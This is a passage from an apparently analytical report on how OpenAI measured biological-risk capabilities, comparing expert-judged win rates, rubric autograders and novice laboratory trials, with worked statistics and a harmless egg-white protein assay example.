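The computer estimates the strengths and *γ* together from all the votes. If longer answers win more often than the models' strengths can explain, *γ* is positive, and the model no longer gets credit for that part of its success. For length, the style difference starts from a ratio:

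(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the length difference by the total length makes a 20-token gap almost no difference between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (0.02), but a large one between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (0.33). The same method can handle headings, bold text and lists, each with its own *γ*.

If o1-preview's answers were 900 words long and the experts' were 300, the ratio would be 0.5. With a *γ* of 1, length alone would then add 0.5 to the model's log-odds. Removing that effect would lower the model's 72.4% win rate on accuracy to about 61%. The lengths and *γ* are invented, but the example shows that a plausible correction could halve the model's lead without reversing it.

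On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, length mattered far more than formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis that also controlled for tone and emoji, gives a coefficient of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headings. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used a similar regression to estimate which answer a model judge would prefer if both were equally long. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's results and the human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

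The method is observational. Li and colleagues warn that length may correlate with quality, for instance when an answer explains its reasoning. In that case, the correction removes credit the model deserves.

Length would be particularly hard to control for in the biology comparisons. Chatbot Arena has many models, and each sometimes gives the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. If the models' protocols were nearly always longer than the experts', the regression would have almost no examples in which the model's protocol was the shorter one, so it couldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of a model having written the answer. OpenAI would need to create such examples by asking the models for some short answers.

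### Whether presentation should count

GPT-4o did better than o1-mini on understanding, but o1-mini did much better on accuracy. If evaluators had mistaken readable answers for accurate ones, GPT-4o should have done better on accuracy too. The published figures therefore contradict the simplest version of the argument that the high win rates mostly reflect presentation, with tidy prose beating a hurried expert's notes.

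An explanation based on length and detail is harder to rule out. A long answer full of exact figures can look accurate but be tiring to read, which would fit o1-mini's results as well as terse, correct instructions would. Publishing the lengths of the answers would help to decide between these explanations and would reveal nothing dangerous.

The usual reply to sceptics is that clear presentation is itself useful to readers. Patient ratings in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* support this. Patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery on a scale where 3 meant the right length, and gave physicians' answers 2.4 and a model's 3.4. They also rated the model's answers much higher for completeness. Beginners may need detail that a specialist would consider padding.

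Whether it is a bias for evaluators to reward style depends on the criterion. For understanding, it isn't a bias, because evaluators are supposed to reward clear writing. For ease of execution, explicit quantities and numbered steps help at the bench, but polish and a confident tone do not. For accuracy, rewarding style is a bias, because a reader who trusts a faulty protocol for its style is worse off.

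A model's answer may win because it is fuller and more useful to a reader, but such a win doesn't show that the model knows more than the expert.

OpenAI could measure the effect of presentation by having an editor rewrite some of the expert answers in a model's style, without adding any facts, and asking evaluators to compare each rewritten answer with the original. If the rewritten versions won 65% of the time on accuracy, the presentation effect would be 0.62 in log-odds. Subtracting that from o1-preview's 0.96, which corresponds to its 72.4% win rate, would leave a win rate of about 58%. If the rewritten versions won only half the time, style alone could not explain o1-preview's lead, but it would still be unclear how much of the lead came from details that the experts knew but left out.

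## Pairwise comparison and rubric scoring on the same questions

OpenAI also used rubrics to grade the models' answers to its long-form biorisk questions. Each answer was graded on its own, so the grade couldn't depend on which of two answers came first or looked more polished. But GPT-4o's rubric results are hard to reconcile with its win rates. Evaluators judged its answers about as accurate as the best experts' answers, yet it seems to have almost never passed the rubric.

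### How the rubrics and the autograder work

In the January 2024 study, an expert scored every answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy, completeness and innovation. Innovation meant new approaches the other rubrics hadn't anticipated. OpenAI chose specific, self-contained tasks partly so that each would have correct answers to check against. In the egg-white example, accuracy would require a dilution step and completeness would require the volumes.

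OpenAI also tried several pass marks for accuracy. Few people scored 9 or 10 outside ideation, so raising the pass mark slightly could cut a respectable pass rate to nearly zero.

Later reports give pass rates instead of scores out of ten. OpenAI didn't state the pass mark for the August 2024 study with GPT-4o. In September, OpenAI plotted each model's average over 200 trials per stage and labelled it "accuracy". It called the equivalent result for o3-mini a pass rate.

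By September, OpenAI was using the pre-mitigation version of o1-preview as an autograder, so the model graded its own answers as well as those of o1-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI checked the autograder's agreement with one trusted biosecurity expert, then adjusted both the rubric and the autograder in response to the expert's feedback. It didn't publish the number of answers the expert marked or the rate of agreement. If OpenAI measured agreement on the same answers that had guided the adjustments, the rate would be too high.

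A high rate of agreement can also mean little when most answers fail. Suppose the expert and the autograder each pass 10% of answers and agree on 90% of them. If they marked at random with those pass rates, they would still agree on 82% (0.1² + 0.9²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

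A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.44 is much less reassuring than 90%.

Some independent evidence suggests that autograders can do this kind of work. In the RAND report *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models for protocols for common laboratory techniques and had an autograder mark the protocols against rubrics. In preliminary tests, the autograder did as well as human experts. Persaud and colleagues say that a more rigorous study is needed before drawing firm conclusions, and their result applies to their own grader and rubrics rather than OpenAI's.

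OpenAI kept using the o1-preview autograder for at least five months. OpenAI (2025) reported rubric results for each stage in the system card for GPT-4.5, a large model without o1's training in step-by-step reasoning. The pre-mitigation version scored 25% on ideation, 28% on acquisition, 59% on magnification, 0% on formulation and 19% on release. The average, 26%, obscures the 0% on formulation. The version with safety training scored 0% at every stage because it refused to answer.

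### The GPT-4o puzzle

The table shows GPT-4o's results alongside those of the people in the August study. The rubric figures are Righetti's because OpenAI gives no numbers for the rubric results in its text, and the figure for GPT-4o alone is particularly rough.

| Who answered | Published | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with only the internet | August 2024 | Rubric | 30–50% |
| Novices with only the internet | August 2024 | Rubric | 20–30% |
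| Novices with GPT-4o | August 2024 | Rubric | 50–70% |
| GPT-4o alone | September 2024 | Rubric, marked by o1-preview | Possibly as low as 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | September 2024 | Accuracy against a top-three expert answer | Won 51.5% |

Random variation in GPT-4o's answers can't explain the low score. If none of 200 answers to a question passed, the true pass rate is very unlikely to be above 1.5%.

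The conflict between the two September results is easier to see with a little arithmetic. Even if every GPT-4o answer that passed the rubric also won its comparison, the remaining wins must have come from answers that failed:

share of comparisons won by failing answers ≥ win rate − pass rate

If both tests used the same questions and the same version of GPT-4o, a pass rate of 2% means that share is at least 49.5%, so nearly all of GPT-4o's wins on accuracy would have come from answers that failed the rubric. Most of the competing expert answers had presumably passed in August, so the evaluators would have preferred a failing answer to a passing one about half the time.

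The two methods rank the models in the same order. GPT-4o had the lowest win rate on accuracy, and OpenAI reported that o1-preview and o1-mini often did significantly better than GPT-4o on the rubric at the four physical stages. The methods differ on how GPT-4o compares with people.

### Refusals, new questions or stricter marking

Refusals are the simplest explanation for the gap, but there are two reasons to doubt it. OpenAI labelled GPT-4o inconsistently, so the rubric chart may show the public version while the win rates come from a research version, and refusals alone could then account for the gap. But the public model would have had to refuse at every stage, and OpenAI said that the safety-trained o1 models consistently refused only at certain stages. OpenAI also used GPT-4o's pass rate as a baseline for o3-mini, which would make little sense if that rate mostly reflected refusals.

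A change of questions is less likely. The head-to-head comparisons reused expert answers from the August study, so they must have reused its questions too. OpenAI describes both September tests as using long-form biorisk questions, and nothing in the card suggests two separate sets.

Stricter marking is more plausible, because OpenAI says it adjusted the rubric. It could have raised the pass mark, required more detail or replaced a human grader with one that reads more literally. A biologist might accept "dilute and mix" because the meaning is obvious, while an autograder might withhold the point because the volumes are missing.

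Stricter marking would also explain the novices' results. In August, 50–70% of novices' answers passed when they could use GPT-4o, compared with 20–30% when they had only the internet. If GPT-4o's own answers had nearly always failed under the August rules, the novices must have found and fixed the faults more than half the time, although most couldn't write a passing answer without the model. Follow-up questions and web searches would have helped, but novices seem unlikely to have fixed so many answers.

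The autograder gave GPT-4.5 59% on magnification, so it wasn't too strict for models outside the o1 family to pass. The score is also evidence that o1-preview didn't simply favour its own family's answers, though a milder preference could still have widened the gap between GPT-4o and the o1 models.

### A ten-step example

A nearly complete answer can fail because of how a rubric scores missing steps. In January 2024, an answer that missed an early step lost the points for later steps in the same part of the task, but OpenAI didn't say whether that rule still applied in September.

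Suppose the full procedure for measuring the protein in egg white has these ten steps:

1. Dilute the egg white 200-fold.
2. Prepare six reference samples with known amounts of protein.
3. Prepare a blank with no protein.
4. Put the same small volume of each liquid into its own tube.
5. Add the dye.
6. Mix gently, without making bubbles.
7. Wait ten minutes.
8. Measure how blue each tube is.
9. Plot the readings from the reference samples.
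10. Use the plot to work out how much protein the egg white contains.

Answer A leaves out step 1 but gives the other nine. Answer B gives steps 1 to 6 and then stops.

| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each step | 9 | 6 |
| Stop at the first gap | 0 | 6 |
| Stop at the first gap in each half | 5 | 6 |

Many readers would prefer A because it reaches a result and an experienced biologist would fill in the missing dilution. B ends with blue tubes and no measurement. Stopping at the first gap is a sensible rule only if the user can't repair a protocol, and is otherwise too harsh.

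A simple model shows how much the rule could reduce a pass rate. Suppose each of the ten steps is equally likely to appear in an answer, independently of the others, and the pass mark is 8.

| Chance of including each step | Pass rate with one point per step | Pass rate when marking stops at the first gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 43% |
| 80% | 68% | 17% |
| 70% | 38% | 6% |
| 60% | 17% | 2% |

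The rule makes small differences in quality look large, but it doesn't fully explain the puzzle. If marking stopped at the first gap in both months, pass rates of 30–50% would mean that the experts included about 86–92% of the steps, while a pass rate of 2% would mean that GPT-4o included about 61%. A biologist comparing the two answers would probably notice that one was missing four steps out of ten.

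The calculation changes if omissions aren't independent. A model that answers the same question 200 times may leave out the same early step every time. Its answers could then contain 90% of the required content and still have a pass rate of 0%. OpenAI seems to have used only one question per stage, so one consistent omission could reduce a stage's pass rate to 0%. GPT-4.5's 0% on formulation may be an example. For this to explain GPT-4o's near-zero scores throughout, the model would have to make a consistent omission at every stage, which is possible but a bit of a coincidence.

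Partial credit and all-or-nothing marking can give results that differ just as widely with real outputs. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, tested models on turning ordinary laboratory protocols into programs for a liquid-handling robot. GPT-5.5's programs averaged 86 out of 100 for quality, but only 17.7% passed all the checks needed to run. Claude Opus 4.7's programs averaged 82, and 7.5% passed. Someone comparing these programs with a human's work might reasonably judge them close in quality, even though most wouldn't run.

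### What evaluators can miss

A grader with a rubric knows what to look for, while an evaluator comparing two answers has to notice omissions. The other answer can help with this. For example, an evaluator who reads about dilution in the expert's protocol may realise that the model's protocol skips it. If both answers omit the step, the evaluator has no such reminder, but the omission wouldn't affect the win rate anyway because it hurts both equally.

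No published study has measured how often biologists miss such gaps, but *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on them. The researchers deleted a critical step from each of 500 ordinary biology protocols and asked models to diagnose and repair them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly identified the type of error in nearly 80% of cases, but their repairs scored only about 39 out of 100. When the researchers instead replaced an exact instruction with a vague one, such as adding "an appropriate amount" of a liquid, the models identified fewer than half of the errors. These models were explicitly asked to find a fault, whereas an evaluator choosing the better of two answers is not, and may have less reason to look for one.

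Gaps may also become more obvious when someone tries to use an answer. OpenAI had six biologists answer the long-form questions with o1-preview's help over a week. They found it useful, but reported that it struggled with details on extremely long protocols. An evaluator who makes more than a hundred comparisons is unlikely to study each protocol that closely.

o3-mini's results also suggest that a model can beat experts' answers without matching experts at finding mistakes. In the card that gave its head-to-head results, OpenAI also reported a test with 108 open-ended questions about ordinary laboratory protocols containing serious errors. The model had to explain how to fix each protocol after learning what had gone wrong. Pre-mitigation o3-mini scored 18%, while the median expert scored 42%. Finding a fault is a different task from writing a protocol, and different experts took part, so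 the two results don't contradict each other. But the open-ended test had right answers, and a fluent explanation of the wrong fix would have earned nothing.

Overlooked omissions probably helped GPT-4o in the head-to-head comparisons. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the evaluators were comparing its answers with strong expert answers, which should have exposed many of the gaps. Stricter marking in September seems the most likely main cause, and a rule of stopping at the first gap would have increased its effect. If so, many of the August experts' answers would have failed the September test too, and GPT-4o's near-zero pass rate wouldn't show that it was worse than the experts.

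OpenAI could easily check this by running the September autograder on the expert answers from the comparisons. If most of those answers failed, both GPT-4o and the experts fell short of a very demanding standard, and the evaluators may have been right to judge them about equal. If most passed, the evaluators were overlooking faults that disqualify an answer under the rubric, and the win rates on accuracy would be much less trustworthy.

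### Agreement on rankings but not on single answers

Jiang and colleagues provide the best available comparison of rubric scores and expert preferences for biology protocols. They built ProtoPilot, a system that writes laboratory protocols and converts them into instructions for robots. They scored it and its competitors with a seven-part rubric on 294 harmless tasks in molecular and synthetic biology. Three laboratory scientists then ranked the outputs of seven AI systems on 34 requests, without knowing which system had written each one.

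The two rankings of the systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.929, where 1 means identical order. Spearman's formula for *n* systems, with *d* as the difference between a system's two ranks, is:

correlation = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

For seven systems, a rank correlation of 0.929 means that the squared rank differences add up to 4. Without ties, that happens only if two separate pairs of neighbours swap places and the other systems keep theirs. One swap was apparently just below ProtoPilot, which came first in both rankings. The rubric put BioProAgent second, while the scientists put LabScript-AI there.

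The scientists agreed much less about individual requests. Jiang and colleagues report Kendall's *W*, a measure of agreement between several rankings, of 0.495, and describe it as moderate. But three people who ranked at random would average 0.33. The figure is easier to interpret as the average correlation between two scientists' rankings:

average correlation = (3 × 0.495 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.24

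One scientist ranked ProtoPilot first on 38% of requests, while the other two did so on 82% and 91%. The overall ranking could still be stable because individual disagreements partly cancel out over 34 requests.

This result supports using either method to compare how well models write protocols. It doesn't resolve the GPT-4o puzzle, because all seven competitors were AI systems, so the study didn't test whether a rubric and a panel of experts would agree on how a model compares with a person. Human answers differ from models' answers in length and style, which can affect evaluators and graders differently.

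ProtoPilot's rubric score also deserves slightly less weight because the system revises its drafts until they pass rubric-based criteria, which should help it do well on a similar rubric. Its success with the scientists is more convincing because they ranked the finished protocols blind. A developer that trained a model on a biorisk rubric would face the same problem, and comparisons by people who hadn't seen the rubric would be a useful check.

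### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric measures only what its designers thought to include. Persaud and colleagues list clarity and the order of steps among the problems that rubric designers still have to solve. If a grader just ticks off the ten egg-white steps, an answer that gives them in the wrong order could score 10, even though adding the dye before diluting the egg white would ruin the measurement. A human evaluator would have a good chance of noticing the error. Rubrics can also penalise a sound method that their designers didn't anticipate. OpenAI's January 2024 innovation score was meant to reward such methods, but the later cards don't mention it.

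Rubrics may also reward patience as much as expertise, because someone who searches carefully and writes everything down can earn many of the points without knowing which ones matter most. One commentator was puzzled that novices scored about as well as experts in OpenAI's August results. Righetti's figures do show a gap between the two groups when they had only the internet, but not a large one.

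Longer answers can also score higher on a rubric, because each extra sentence may mention a required item. An answer may lose nothing for irrelevant or mistaken additions unless the rubric deducts points for them. Rubric designers can fix this by listing serious errors as well as required content.

### Reliability, cost and comparison over time

Supporters of comparative judgement, which No More Marking uses for school essays, argue that people are better at comparing two pieces of work than at giving one a mark. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out its theory in 1927. Judges typically compare each essay with many others, and a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry turns the results into a single scale. Teachers can then find the point on that scale where work becomes good enough to pass.

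OpenAI's comparisons lacked most of that structure, because they compared the models' answers only with top-scoring expert answers. The win rates therefore don't show whether a model's answers were good enough to pass the rubric. Including a few expert answers that had barely passed would have provided that reference point. If GPT-4o had lost to those answers most of the time, its low pass rate would be much easier to explain.

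An autograder is consistent, and OpenAI could easily run it on 200 answers per question. But if it misapplies one line of the rubric, it will repeat the mistake on all 200 answers, and the average score will look very precise despite being inaccurate.

Pairwise comparison by experts costs much more than rubric scoring by a language model. If each of the 5,575 comparisons in September took ten minutes, the evaluators spent about 930 hours on them. At the $100 an hour that OpenAI paid its experts for the January study, that would cost about $93,000. A language model did all 3,000 gradings for the rubric chart in the same card (three models, five stages and 200 trials). OpenAI had to pay specialists to write the rubrics and check the grader, but it can spread that expense over every later model. An autograder also exposes fewer people to dangerous information.

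Rubric scores should be easier to compare over time than pairwise win rates, as long as the questions, rubric and grader stay the same. OpenAI used the same base model as its grader from September 2024 to February 2025, but it didn't publish version numbers for the rubric, so readers can't tell whether it adjusted the rubric further. In the pairwise comparisons, the expert answers apparently stayed the same, but evaluators could join, leave or change their standards. OpenAI could have checked for drift by giving later evaluators some of GPT-4o's original answers.

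Refusals complicate comparisons over time under both methods. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, includes open questions graded by rubric in its biology tests. It corrects older models' scores for refusals on some of these tests, because Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. Without that correction, a newer model could appear more capable just because it answered more often.

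### When a test stops being informative

Both methods become less useful as models improve. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't show whether a model that always beats the three expert answers is slightly or vastly better. A rubric reaches its limit when models routinely include every item on it.

In January 2025, OpenAI wrote that its rubric test was "reaching a point of saturation" because pre-mitigation models seemed to synthesise biorisk information quite well. The supporting result was surprisingly modest, since it showed only that o3-mini achieved either twice GPT-4o's pass rate or a pass rate above 20% at each of the four physical stages. If GPT-4o passed 1% of the time, o3-mini could have met that condition by passing 2% of the time. Its actual pass rates may have been far higher, but a rate just above 20% would also have met the condition and left plenty of room for improvement.

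GPT-4.5's scores a month later ranged from 0% to 59%, which also shows that a developer could still have used the rubric to distinguish a weaker model from a stronger one. OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 performed below o1 and o3-mini on most of its tests for severe risks, so these scores don't prove that the strongest models had room to improve.

OpenAI may have meant that the test had stopped affecting its decisions. The condition of doubling GPT-4o's rate or exceeding 20% reads like a warning threshold, and once every new reasoning model crosses it, further gains don't change the outcome. A harder rubric, for example one that required more details or set a higher pass mark, could have kept the test useful for longer. To compare new models with earlier ones, OpenAI would then have had to re-mark the earlier models' answers, which is easy with an autograder.

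## What a high win rate shows about biological risk

A high win rate on long-form biorisk questions matters for safety only if it means that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. That inference needs four premises:

1. Evaluators really do prefer the model's answers to the experts'.
2. The answers they prefer are more correct.
3. Correct answers help the person who reads them.
4. That help changes what the person can do in a laboratory.

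The head-to-head comparisons directly test only the first of the four premises, and modest doubts about the others add up. If each premise has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. This 41% measures the strength of the argument rather than the probability of danger, because a model could be dangerous in ways the comparisons don't cover. For example, it might be poor at writing protocols but good at helping a beginner correct mistakes.

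### From preferred answers to correct ones

The first premise is fairly well supported for o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini, at least on the questions OpenAI used. It doesn't hold for GPT-4o on accuracy, where the evaluators were evenly split.

The second premise has less support, because the evaluators judged the procedures only by reading them. The o1 models did well on the rubric at the four physical stages, which counts in their favour, but their results were mixed on tests with an answer key. The table compares o1 with people on four tests, using figures from OpenAI's December 2024 card and *GPT-4.5 System Card*.

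| Test | o1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head comparison, accuracy | Won 75% | Top-three expert answers |
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 59% | 40% (average) |
| BioLP-Bench, finding mistakes in protocols | 33–34% | 38.4% (average) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended repair of protocols | 24% | 42% (median) |

The people in the last row were 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. They did far better than o1 at explaining how to fix serious errors in ordinary protocols, although o1 usually beat experts at writing protocols.

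These results are compatible, as are o3-mini's similar ones, but a model that often can't repair a serious error in someone else's protocol may also leave one in its own. Even tests of similar skills can produce very different scores, so success in one format may not carry over to another. BioLP-Bench notes that GPT-4o and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53% and 48% on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, but 17% and 7.1% on BioLP-Bench itself.

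The second premise is probably true on average for the o1 models, since several biases would all have to favor the models for worse answers to win 75% of comparisons. It is unknown how often the winning answers would work in practice.

### From a correct answer to a better-informed reader

OpenAI's evidence on the third premise came mostly from experts. All six biologists who used o1-preview for a week told OpenAI that it sped up their searches, and two said it gave them information they wouldn't have found online. Four of the seven who used o3-mini reported both benefits. These surveys were small and had no control group, and experts are better able than beginners to notice when a model is wrong.

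*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without language models. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds, did coding and long-form tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

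The headline result was that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices with only the internet. That number is an odds ratio, so it overstates the change in accuracy. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high:

odds at 5% = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053

0.053 × 4.16 = 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.219 / 1.219 = 18%

Novices still gained a lot from using models. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. As in OpenAI's comparisons, the experts worked quickly, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and no help from colleagues.

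A win rate measures what a model writes by itself, so it can overstate how much of the model's knowledge reaches a user. Models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, while assisted novices scored 25.3%. The reverse happened on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

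The other result is from the long-form virology task, whose format is probably the closest to that of OpenAI's long-form biorisk questions. Novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without them. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models had less to add because every participant received the key scientific paper. They also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, and some models refused to help. The result is therefore weak evidence that models don't help with long answers. By contrast, in OpenAI's August 2024 study, novices' pass rates on the long-form questions roughly doubled with GPT-4o.

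The third premise looks sound for questions that people answer on a computer. Safety training may not have hindered the participants with models much, since 89.6% of them gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. Some may have encountered refusals without mentioning them, but the figure supports OpenAI's decision to publish win rates for pre-mitigation models.

### From a better-informed reader to laboratory work

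The best evidence on the fourth premise comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Righetti was one of its two senior authors. The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

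Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They got safety training, four hours of training in using language models, and a list of goals, but no protocols. The five tasks included accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus widely used in gene therapy. Together they stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used models.

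| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same, among people with near-complete attendance | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The two groups differed by one person on the main outcome. The gain in cell culture was not quite statistically significant among all participants (*P* = 0.059), but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session (*P* = 0.025). People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the later tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them.

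A statistical model chosen after the trial pooled the tasks and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a small reduction in success, no effect or a doubling.

The trial was much less informative than planned because so few people finished. The researchers had expected completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.1. The interval for the observed ratio on the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial didn't rule out the effect it was designed to detect. Even if models had tripled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with such low completion rates would have had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect.

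The trial is still strong evidence against reading a win rate as a measure of practical help. Participants could use o3 and other models newer than any with a published win rate, and the models' safety classifiers were off. GPT-5 became available partway through. If writing better protocols than experts led directly to laboratory success, the group with models should have done much better than the group without them.

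The details only partly support the explanation that beginners lack manual skill, which text can't supply. Growing cells takes sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy, yet more than half the internet-only group managed it. DNA assembly went much worse, and the models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for it. Part of the barrier was therefore bad information, which better models could remove. Participants also had trouble using the models effectively. Those who used them more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

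A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, similarly object that developers' tests barely cover access to infrastructure. They add that quite a lot of people already have such access, and that the importance of manual skill may be somewhat exaggerated. But an attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks, practise at home and use the much stronger models now available. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

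The fourth premise therefore had weak support in mid-2025. Models probably helped a little in the laboratory, but much less than the gains on computer-based tasks would suggest.

### Why a win rate can neither rule out danger nor prove it

When a developer uses a test to rule out danger, Righetti suggests asking whether the test is clearly easier than the real task and whether the model clearly fails it. If both are true, the result is reassuring. For example, a model that can't write down how to measure the protein in egg white is unlikely to coach a beginner through the measurement.

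A model that wins more than half its comparisons against top-scoring expert answers hasn't clearly failed, so the result can't rule out danger, regardless of how hard the test was.

The test doesn't give a simple answer to whether a model could help a beginner. Writing one protocol is easier than coaching, which also involves working out what went wrong when an experiment fails. But beating a top-three expert is harder than being useful, since a beginner only needs a protocol that works. Under the assumptions used earlier for a group of ten experts, a model exactly as good as the group would win only 18% of its comparisons. It could still write protocols that a beginner could follow, so a low win rate wouldn't rule out that a model could help one.

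A high win rate doesn't prove danger either, because harmless models can also write good protocols. Suppose that before the test there is a 20% chance that a model could meaningfully help a novice in the laboratory. Suppose also that 95% of models that could do so would win more than half their comparisons, and that 60% of models that couldn't would also win more than half. Then:

chance of danger after a win rate above 50% = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 28%

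chance of danger after a win rate below 50% = (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 3%

The high win rate raises the estimate only from 20% to 28%, while the low one cuts it to 3%. The inputs are invented, but tests that many harmless models pass typically produce this kind of lopsided result. The 3% figure assumes that dangerous models rarely lose to the experts, which is doubtful because the experts are such strong opponents. Ho and Berg reach a similar conclusion about biology benchmarks in general, finding that poor scores are reassuring but good ones are highly ambiguous.

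### How the models could still be Medium

A model that writes protocols as well as a top expert could plausibly save another expert time, so the win rates are consistent with a Medium rating, which concerned help for experts. But the win rates didn't determine the rating, since GPT-4o matched the experts on accuracy and was still rated Low.

OpenAI argued in September 2024 that the o1 models did not enable non-experts to make biological threats because doing so takes hands-on laboratory skills that the models "cannot replace". OpenAI could consistently accept the first three premises and reject the fourth, but it had little direct evidence for this position. It was still developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and was using written tests as early indicators.

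Righetti applied the two questions to three multiple-choice tests that OpenAI reported in the same card. OpenAI later published expert scores for the tacit knowledge test, and the table adds one of them.

| Test | o1-preview | Experts | Clear failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81% | About 79%, with internet access | No |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69.1% | 63% (80th percentile) | No |
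| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | About 60% | Yes |

The only test that o1-preview clearly failed was Cloning Scenarios, which has the weakest connection to the threat. FutureHouse designed it to show whether models can assist professional researchers. Its questions are intricate puzzles about assembling DNA, and the experts solved them with specialised software that o1-preview didn't have. o1-preview's results on the other two tests gave no good reason to think that it would fail to help a novice.

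In December 2024, OpenAI also described its results as a lower bound on risk, partly because people who use a model for weeks or months might get more out of it than the tests could capture. This caution is sensible, but a lower bound can't support a claim that a model falls short of the next risk level.

The Medium rating was therefore reasonable, but based on little evidence. The laboratory trial later gave it some support, since stronger models didn't clearly increase novices' success. OpenAI's confidence seems to have declined before then. In January 2025, OpenAI changed "cannot replace" to "cannot yet replace". A month later, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) omitted the sentence about non-experts. The company still rated the model Medium but wrote that several tests put its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices".

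### What an outsider can check

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, gives outsiders a checklist of 28 criteria. They cover the threat a test addresses, how graders mark it, how the developer elicited the model's best performance, the results, the human baseline and the conclusions. The standard rates how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test with full documentation would score well.

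Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The rubric-graded version of OpenAI's long-form biorisk questions met 8 of the 22 applicable criteria at least partly, compared with 11 of 20 for OpenAI's open-ended ProtocolQA. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

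No report met seven of the criteria. None gave an example question, full details of how the developer prompted and equipped the model, or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusions.

The reviewed reports contained no head-to-head comparisons with experts. Some of the same criteria can be applied to OpenAI's earlier cards:

| What STREAM asks for | What OpenAI published about the comparisons |
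|---|---|
| A result that would rule danger in or out | None |
| An example question and answer | None |
| Number of questions | None |
| Who the graders were | 44 or 46 biology experts with PhDs, without their specialisms |
| Agreement between graders | None |
| Safety training of the tested models | Pre- or post-mitigation, with one inconsistent label |
| Uncertainty in the results | None |
| Who wrote the human answers | Top-scoring experts with internet access, without their number |

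Secrecy explains only the missing example, because the number of questions and the level of agreement between evaluators would not help an attacker. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can share even an example by redacting the dangerous parts, as OpenAI has done before. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, could inspect other sensitive details and vouch for them publicly.

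Outsiders can recalculate margins of error under stated assumptions, look for inconsistencies between cards, and compare the win rates with other tests, but they cannot check whether the winning answers were correct.

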